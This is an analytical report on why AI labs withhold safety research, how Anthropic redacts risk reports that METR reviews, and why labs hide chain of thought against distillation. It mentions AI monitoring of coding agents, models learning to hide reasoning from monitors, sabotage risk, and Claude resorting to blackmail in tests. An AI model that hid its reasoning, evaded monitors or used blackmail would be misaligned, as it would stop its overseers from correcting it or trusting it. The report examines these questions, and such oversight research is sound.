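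Lab researchers also publish with outsiders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used an AI model to classify every paper accepted by the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, only 42 of which DeepMind led, while OpenAI staff appear on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. The study leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Even so, it shows that the field has spread far beyond its founders. Safety papers grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, before the year's last conference, and the safety organisations and funders that the study tracks were involved in only about a sixth of the 2026 papers it could check. A foreign government would still have plenty of AI safety research to read if the frontier labs stopped publishing.

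Some of what the labs released in 2026 is detailed enough to interest an attacker. For example, the Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI's account of how it monitors its own coding agents. A powerful reasoning model reads each agent's full conversation, including its chain of thought and use of software tools, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's wishes or break security rules. OpenAI also disclosed a training mistake that a company concerned only with its image would have kept quiet. It had accidentally graded the chain of thought of some released models, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence of damage.

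Broader measures of openness look worse. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall is an artefact, because the researchers changed the criteria and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. But OpenAI also dropped from second to fifth among the six companies that the index has covered since 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, with companies increasingly withholding training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. These are ordinary trade secrets, and a lab can guard them while still publishing its safety methods.

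### What OpenAI expected in 2018

OpenAI predicted some of this in its 2018 Charter, when it was still a nonprofit. It promised to do the research needed to make advanced AI safe and to get other developers to adopt that research. It was publishing most of its work at the time, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected these concerns to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

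The first prediction came true, though not only because of safety and security. OpenAI also came to have products to protect, and its competitors could use almost anything it published about training. The second prediction has held up less well. OpenAI published more safety papers in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, but French-Owen still thought it should publish far more of its safety work. A former employee found it getting harder to publish policy research, which the Charter had named as something to share.

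The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In April, the company's chief executive had published a newer statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman promised continued work on alignment and collaboration with other companies and governments, but did not repeat the commitment to share safety research. He also said OpenAI's worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, had been misplaced. That worry was about the model's effects on society rather than about losing secrets to a foreign state, though the Charter's phrase "security concerns" could cover either.

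### Two groups that feared progress itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on alignment, went much further than any frontier lab in withholding research. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its director Nate Soares announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI had no product to protect, and none of the five reasons Soares gave for the policy concerned foreign spies.

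One of Soares's reasons was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He explained this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy but does not make computers any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he thought, it should spread them as widely as possible. But he thought they might turn out to be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. He also thought nobody could tell in advance where an insight would lead in five or ten years.

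Soares also argued that openness was slowing the research. MIRI's staff shied away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Writing for outsiders took time, and few outsiders had found the half-finished ideas useful. Soares admitted that the policy had a real drawback, since it would make it harder to work with the few researchers elsewhere who shared MIRI's interests.

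Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the policy as an experiment. He told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that it would at least produce data on what happens when a research organisation adopts it.

Conjecture, a London alignment start-up, later adopted a similar rule. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to label every project secret, private or public. They share secret projects only with chosen individuals and private ones only with chosen groups. The company wanted to contain any information that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It thought alignment research would inevitably produce some of this information.

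MIRI and Conjecture decided whom to trust based on what people would do with the knowledge, so a reckless company would have been unwelcome whether it was American or Chinese. MIRI considered sharing findings with other closed safety groups and with groups that took security and the common good seriously.

### What each motive predicts

When a lab withholds a paper, it keeps the work from Chinese intelligence, American competitors and university researchers alike, so the decision alone doesn't show which of them the lab was worried about. Who can see the work privately and what kinds of findings the lab withholds are better clues.

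| Motive | What the lab would hold back | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Anything a foreign state could use, including weak points in safeguards | Domestic labs and agencies that the lab trusts to keep secrets |
| Commercial rivalry | Methods that make a product better or cheaper | Outsiders who don't compete with the lab, usually under contract |
| Reputation | Embarrassing results, and problems without solutions | Almost nobody, though harmless techniques would still come out |
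| Legal exposure | Findings that could become evidence against the company | Lawyers, and regulators with a right to see them |
| Effort of writing up | Small improvements, engineering work, unfinished results | Anyone who asks |
| Fear of speeding up AI | Insights that would make models more powerful | Cautious groups in any country |

The clearest difference between a lab that fears espionage and one that fears commercial rivals is how it treats its domestic competitors. A lab that worries only about China can give a new alignment method to another American lab, because they are on the same side, while a lab that worries about its market share will keep the method from China and other American labs.

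Commercial rivalry and fear of espionage are harder to tell apart in practice. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are both competitors and foreign companies, so a lab could want to keep its methods from them for either reason. Fear of spies might also lead a lab to withhold methods from a domestic competitor whose security it doesn't trust. That would be sensible, given how vulnerable frontier labs seem to be.

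Legal risk can give labs reason to withhold safety findings or to disclose them. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of lawsuits in which families blame OpenAI's and Google's chatbots for suicides. An internal study showing that a company already knew about a fault could be very damaging in such a case. But California and the European Union now require some disclosure about the risks of frontier AI, so a company can also face legal trouble for withholding information.

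### How the known cases fit

DeepMind's six-month embargo looks mainly commercial. Its scientists said the company was protecting its edge. Six months is a long time in a market where new models appear every few months, but it could also be long enough to matter in a race with China, so the embargo's length doesn't settle the motive. The reported caution about results that make Gemini look bad is clearer evidence of a commercial motive, because customers and journalists care whether one company's chatbot is less safe than another's, while a foreign intelligence service gains little from knowing it.

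Reputation also explains why OpenAI staff found it harder to publish a problem without a solution. Espionage could explain this only if the problem were a weakness that someone could exploit before OpenAI fixed it, and the former employee was talking about policy papers, which seldom describe such weaknesses. Reporting a problem openly can damage a lab's reputation. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news stories treated this as a fault specific to Claude.

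Remarks by two Anthropic employees suggest that the lab leaves safety techniques unpublished mainly because publishing takes effort and could help others build stronger models, and less because of commercial cost. The fear of helping others overlaps with a fear of China, because a method that strengthens everyone's models strengthens Chinese ones too. The two employees' remarks aren't enough to separate these fears.

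The best test so far is a March 2025 agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, arranged through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". If fear of espionage were the reason for secrecy, we would expect American competitors to tell one another things they would not tell the public, as they do here. But *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the published description does not seem to cover alignment techniques or other ways of making a dangerous model safe. If so, the companies share warnings, which help all of them and give away little, but keep the methods that could give one of them an advantage. That would suggest they keep vulnerabilities from the public for security reasons and techniques from one another because of commercial rivalry.

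Informal sharing complicates the test. A former OpenAI employee told the same author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which probably helps labs in the same city. The author doubted that such talk would reach labs in China. The result is again what we would expect if labs feared espionage, since American labs learn about the breakthroughs and Chinese labs don't, but nobody planned it and it happens because researchers in San Francisco have friends at other companies.

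Contacts with Chinese researchers provide weaker evidence. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a statement of priorities for safety research, lists employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, both of which have ties to the Chinese government. The labs evidently don't treat every conversation about safety as a security risk. But agreeing on which problems matter reveals very little, so even a lab that was very worried about espionage could still send someone.

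Companies can also withhold safety knowledge when espionage isn't an issue. *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses a 2025 study of self-driving cars, in which Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called the data "the new gold". AI labs have the same incentive, because a model that is more reliable than its competitors is easier to sell, particularly to business customers.

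Some companies may publish no safety papers because they have little research to withhold, rather than because they are secretive. The Future of Life Institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The last three give away their models' weights, so fear of theft can hardly explain why they don't publish safety research. The institute also found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

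The transparency scores also vary too much for a shared foreign threat to explain them. IBM got 95 out of 100 in 2025 and xAI got 14, though both are American companies. The comparison is weaker because IBM does not build the most capable models and so has less to protect. Still, Stanford HAI concluded that the scores mainly reflected how much each company chose to prioritise transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives.

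*On closed-door AI safety research* lists more than a dozen motives for withholding safety research, but espionage is not among them. The closest is the danger that malicious people would use published ways around a model's safeguards. The omission is weak evidence that espionage is not a motive, because the author was asking about publication in general, and ordinary researchers may not hear what their company's security staff tell its leaders.

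The remaining evidence, DeepMind's 2023 statement to Congress, is direct, but it is known only from The Washington Times' report. A company talking to American politicians also has good reason to mention China, which is a more appealing explanation than protecting market share. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times had less reason to make the company look good, but they may not have known all the reasons for the new rules. DeepMind could have been motivated by both fear of espionage and competition. It would be easier to tell which mattered more if DeepMind revealed whether OpenAI and Anthropic may read its safety papers during the six months when the public can't.

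## What do labs cut from their risk reports?

Outsiders rarely learn that a withheld paper exists. Cuts in a risk report are easier to study, because the lab can mark each one and let a reviewer read the missing text. Anthropic has done this with METR since October 2025. Over the following year, Anthropic's cuts grew from a few technical details, which METR thought it reasonable to withhold, to most of the evidence METR found most informative.

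### Who may cut what

Anthropic removes some passages from its risk report before publishing it. METR reads the version that still contains them, asks for more evidence in writing or in interviews, and writes its own review. Anthropic can then remove non-public information from the review as well. Under the terms of the latest reviews, METR may tell readers that Anthropic has done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

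In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the information behind them could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It therefore shows its evidence to outside evaluators and has them publish their conclusions.

Readers learn where METR's argument has a gap and how much METR thinks the gap matters. This information is useful only if METR saw the relevant evidence and felt free to be blunt about it.

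### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first report of this kind dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a catastrophe later. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought the model might be able to pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without writing any reasoning that would reveal it.

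Anthropic also asked METR to judge the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
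- Materiality: whether any cut bore on METR's own disagreements with the report.

The cuts were small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each cut in the text and said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR called the cuts "justified on balance" because it thought the missing details would plausibly help competitors and publishing them would do little for safety.

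Only one group of cuts mattered to METR's conclusions. To accept that Opus 4 was too weak to be dangerous, METR needed to know that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of the evidence was an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is the computation a lab would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Such an estimate reflects the size of a training run and the quality of the lab's methods, so a competitor would want it. Anthropic did not publish the number, but at METR's suggestion it told readers that it had shared the estimate with METR.

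METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. The answers were never part of the risk report, so they did not have to be redacted from it.

### Private evidence without redactions

For its March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its confidence was based partly on public evidence that people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

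Anthropic revised the report during the review. METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to use its review of the original. This is sensible because a lab could otherwise correct a weak argument before anyone outside the lab learned of it.

In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, but METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It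 accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

This section had no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted that the section relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. Anthropic summarised the survey's results and kept the rest private. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

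A report with no redactions can therefore be harder to check than a heavily redacted one, because redactions at least show readers where to be suspicious. A summary of a private survey looks like ordinary evidence, and a reader with only the summary would have been unlikely to notice the miscounted answer.

The same difficulty affects METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could deliberately cause harm inside the company that runs them. The four companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the public report. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the public report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That is reassuring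 about the conclusions, but readers still cannot tell how much private evidence the companies declined to release.

### The November assessment

METR got far more access in the autumn of 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

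Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| What METR estimated | Result | Uncertainty |
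|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of improvement, against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | Neither 1.3 nor 3 times would surprise METR |
| Growth in index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 1.5 to 2.8 times from uncertainty in the scores; 1.1 to 2.9 times with other methods of analysis |
| The same growth, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to the tests |
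| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR calls this substantially uncertain |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

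Two of the gaps are especially important. The first, which Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted text. The second is the analysis of bottlenecks that might soon slow the research down, such as a shortage of computing power or data. METR found none that would hold Anthropic back, but readers can't see why. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than the one it could publish.

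The cuts were heavier partly because of the subject. In 2025, Anthropic was arguing that its models were too weak and too well behaved to do much harm, which it could support mainly with test results. In November, METR was asking how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and the best evidence was the research itself. A review from two weeks earlier supports this explanation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different part of the August report, and Anthropic removed nothing from it, though it had the right to veto the review. The comparison is imperfect because the three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and so had fewer secrets to reveal.

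### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report on 14 August and gave METR a private version. The two versions differ on how much AI had sped up the company's research.

In public, Anthropic said that AI was greatly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

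The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself. But the public version presented 2 as a line Anthropic had not reached, while the company privately thought it might have crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

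A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

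Protecting research secrets does not explain the difference between the two versions well. Competitors would not learn how to pass a factor of two from an admission that Anthropic might have done so. At most, they would learn that AI is useful for research, which they could already learn from the public report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems. A wish to avoid alarming readers or ordinary caution in drafting would explain the softer wording better, but there is no public evidence of which it was. Readers had to wait almost twelve weeks for METR's correction.

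### Which developers does Anthropic have in mind?

Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers could include OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the description doesn't mention any government. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by arguing that other labs could use the details to speed up their own work, and that the information was commercially sensitive. These are mainly concerns about competitors, and they resemble the commercial reason Anthropic gave in 2025.

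Even so, fear of espionage could have played a part, because the missing material would also interest a foreign state. Estimates of algorithmic progress would show how much Anthropic gains from better methods, which would help a developer that can't buy enough chips. An analysis of bottlenecks would help a government decide whether to spend on data, chips or people, and forecasts would suggest how much time it has to catch up.

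A third possible motive is fear of speeding up AI in general. On 12 September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Someone who believes the industry should slow down has good reason to hide research methods from every developer. Hiding them also helps Anthropic stay ahead, so it is hard to tell whether the company is acting on principle or out of self-interest.

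Anthropic's choice of METR provides a little more evidence. It gave METR access only months after attackers had stolen one of the nonprofit's keys and probed its systems. A company preoccupied with foreign spies might have hesitated, but METR's staff did their work at Anthropic, which may have limited what they took away. As with DeepMind's embargo, it would be more useful to know whether American competitors are allowed to read what the public can't. Espionage could justify many of the November cuts, but Anthropic didn't give it as the reason for them.

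### What readers can still check

METR's public graph of index scores includes Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. But outsiders can't test those models and METR didn't, so everyone is relying on scores that Anthropic supplied.

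Readers can also test METR's conclusion against other figures. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher could accomplish. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

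Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace at which models improve, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work. Capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the lab's methods. For capability to improve twice as fast while compute grows at its usual rate, the methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in methods varies with the square root of each. Squaring two and three shows that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

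Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. It is encouraging that the two figures roughly agree, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's calculation depends on a simple model of research.

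A foreign analyst can do the same calculation and conclude that Anthropic sped up its research, though the redactions hide the details of how.

Outsiders have much less evidence for how much of the acceleration is due to AI, or for the absence of bottlenecks. Yet these findings matter most for what happens next, because a speed-up that comes from AI may grow as AI improves. They have already influenced forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would prefer automated researchers to its entire human research staff. Before METR's assessment, the forecaster who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Afterwards, all the forecasters thought it likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, though they said this depended on METR being right.

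METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to put it together. This uncertainty is a strong reason to let more people see the evidence. Cotra had already argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that the science of losing control of AI is too young for people to rely on expert verdicts, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk. By contrast, an auditor's signature on a company's accounts is useful because accountants agree on the rules. METR's team did not fully agree about the acceleration, and other researchers might well read the same data differently.

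### METR's dependence on access

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to their models and free credits for running them. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

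Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR reached a conclusion. The public knows this evidence is missing only because METR mentioned it.

METR has agreed with Anthropic four times that the risk was low, in October 2025, March 2026, May 2026 and its November review of the August report. A reviewer afraid of losing access might do the same, but so would an independent one if the risk really was low. METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In May it found that a section failed to support its own claim, and in November it found that the public report understated the acceleration.

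METR's dependence on being invited may be easier to see in how it discusses the redactions. In 2025, it said clearly that they were justified. In November 2026, it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". That is mild language for the loss of most of the best evidence. METR may have been protecting its next invitation, or it may have seen the material and thought Anthropic's reason had some merit. Mowshowitz, who needed no invitation, was hardly harsher. He would have preferred fewer cuts but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

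Others besides Anthropic could choose who reads the full text. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can also request an outside review of its risk reports. When Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and he urged it to request one next time. A reviewer appointed by the Trust would still need Anthropic's cooperation, but would not have to stay on good terms with the company's managers to be asked back.

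## Why do labs hide their models' reasoning, and who loses by it?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also withhold their models' full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Every paying customer sees only a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic now say they do this mainly to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. When OpenAI began doing it in 2024, it gave other reasons, including competition.

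### Learning from another model's text

To distil a model, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. The student predicts the teacher's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it gives the teacher's next token a low probability, training adjusts its weights to raise that probability. After enough examples, the student writes much as the teacher would, even in reply to new questions.

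Suppose a teacher model is asked to fix a bug in a program. Its answer may be one changed line, which teaches the student model little about finding the next bug. Its chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens and include the files it checked, the explanation it rejected and how it tested the repair. A student trained on that reasoning practices each of those steps.

Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8% (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). OpenAI also found that exact reasoning made better training material than summaries in tests on coding and defensive security (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Both labs had an interest in this result, but it is what anyone would expect given how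 the training works.

The protection a summary gives depends on how good the student model was to begin with. Hiding the full reasoning removed a little over a quarter of the gain if Anthropic's student would have scored 50% without this training, and more than four-fifths if it would have scored 70%.

Showing only summaries of a teacher model's reasoning doesn't stop a rival from using the model in ways that don't require that reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, using it as the reward model for training DeepSeek's own models. Distillers also use models to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

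### The campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

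In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. According to Euronext (2026), it wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could match, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

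OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, The News reported. Google's security researchers documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the labs in a joint advisory, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and listed the models and skills each company had targeted.

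Parts of the list are puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025. DeepSeek may have used it for a later version of V3, in which case the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away for others to build on.

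These oddities don't clear the companies, since Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But the advisory is not fully independent confirmation of the labs' claims. OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the agencies repeated details Anthropic had already published, such as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours.

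The number of exchanges also can't establish how much any Chinese model gained from distillation, because a model's ability depends on its developer's chips, engineers and other data as well. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, and it may be right. It also argues that this dependence strengthens the case for controls on chip exports, which it has long supported.

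### Copying, theft and the Chinese state

Linwei Ding took files from Google's network, whereas a distiller gets only a model's answers, usually by paying for them. The distiller trains an imitation on that text without ever having the model's weights or code. The labs object that distillers use false accounts and breach the terms of use. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Export controls did not cover distillation in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

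Distillation is also a normal way to build AI, and labs use it to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary development with unauthorised copying. The White House made a similar distinction when its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, praised "legitimate AI distillation" while condemning covert copying on an industrial scale, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

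The evidence against the companies is much stronger than the evidence against the Chinese government. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises the agencies as saying that Beijing tacitly encouraged them.

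Two other pieces of evidence are relevant to the state's role. DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. This suggests that DeepSeek was preparing to obey Chinese censors, as any developer in China must. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) describes research that would give the armed forces a reason to welcome distillation, but their interest in the technique doesn't link them to these campaigns.

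The campaigns therefore look like commercial copying that could benefit a state. A judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions for lack of the same link to a state. The difference between commercial copying and state espionage may matter little to a lab worried about China's military, since the government could use a Chinese company's models however the company trained them.

### From raw reasoning to summaries

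OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Willison, a software developer who quotes the statement in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train on reasoning it had paid to develop.

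The point about monitoring is a real safety argument, because grading a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. Without that training, the reasoning might contain offensive or dangerous material that OpenAI didn't want customers to see, and hiding the reasoning reduced the pressure to train such material out.

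OpenAI's list didn't mention foreign states. It also came slightly before the earliest distillation the US agencies describe, which they date to late 2024. OpenAI may have foreseen the danger, but it gave competition in general as its reason.

For a time, competition pushed labs to show more of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 showed its full reasoning in January 2025, and OpenAI soon showed more of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its reasoning too. In May 2025, Google switched to summaries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 4. Google described the summaries as easier to follow. Anthropic said a smaller model would condense long passages of reasoning, and invited developers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

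Labs also send developers reasoning in encrypted form. Developers can't read it, but their programs can return it to the model, which continues from where it stopped.

By late 2026 the labs were giving different reasons for hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models approach the abilities of the best American models without comparable safeguards, and that copying helps overseas labs keep pace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, presents protecting exact reasoning as a safety measure, especially in cybersecurity.

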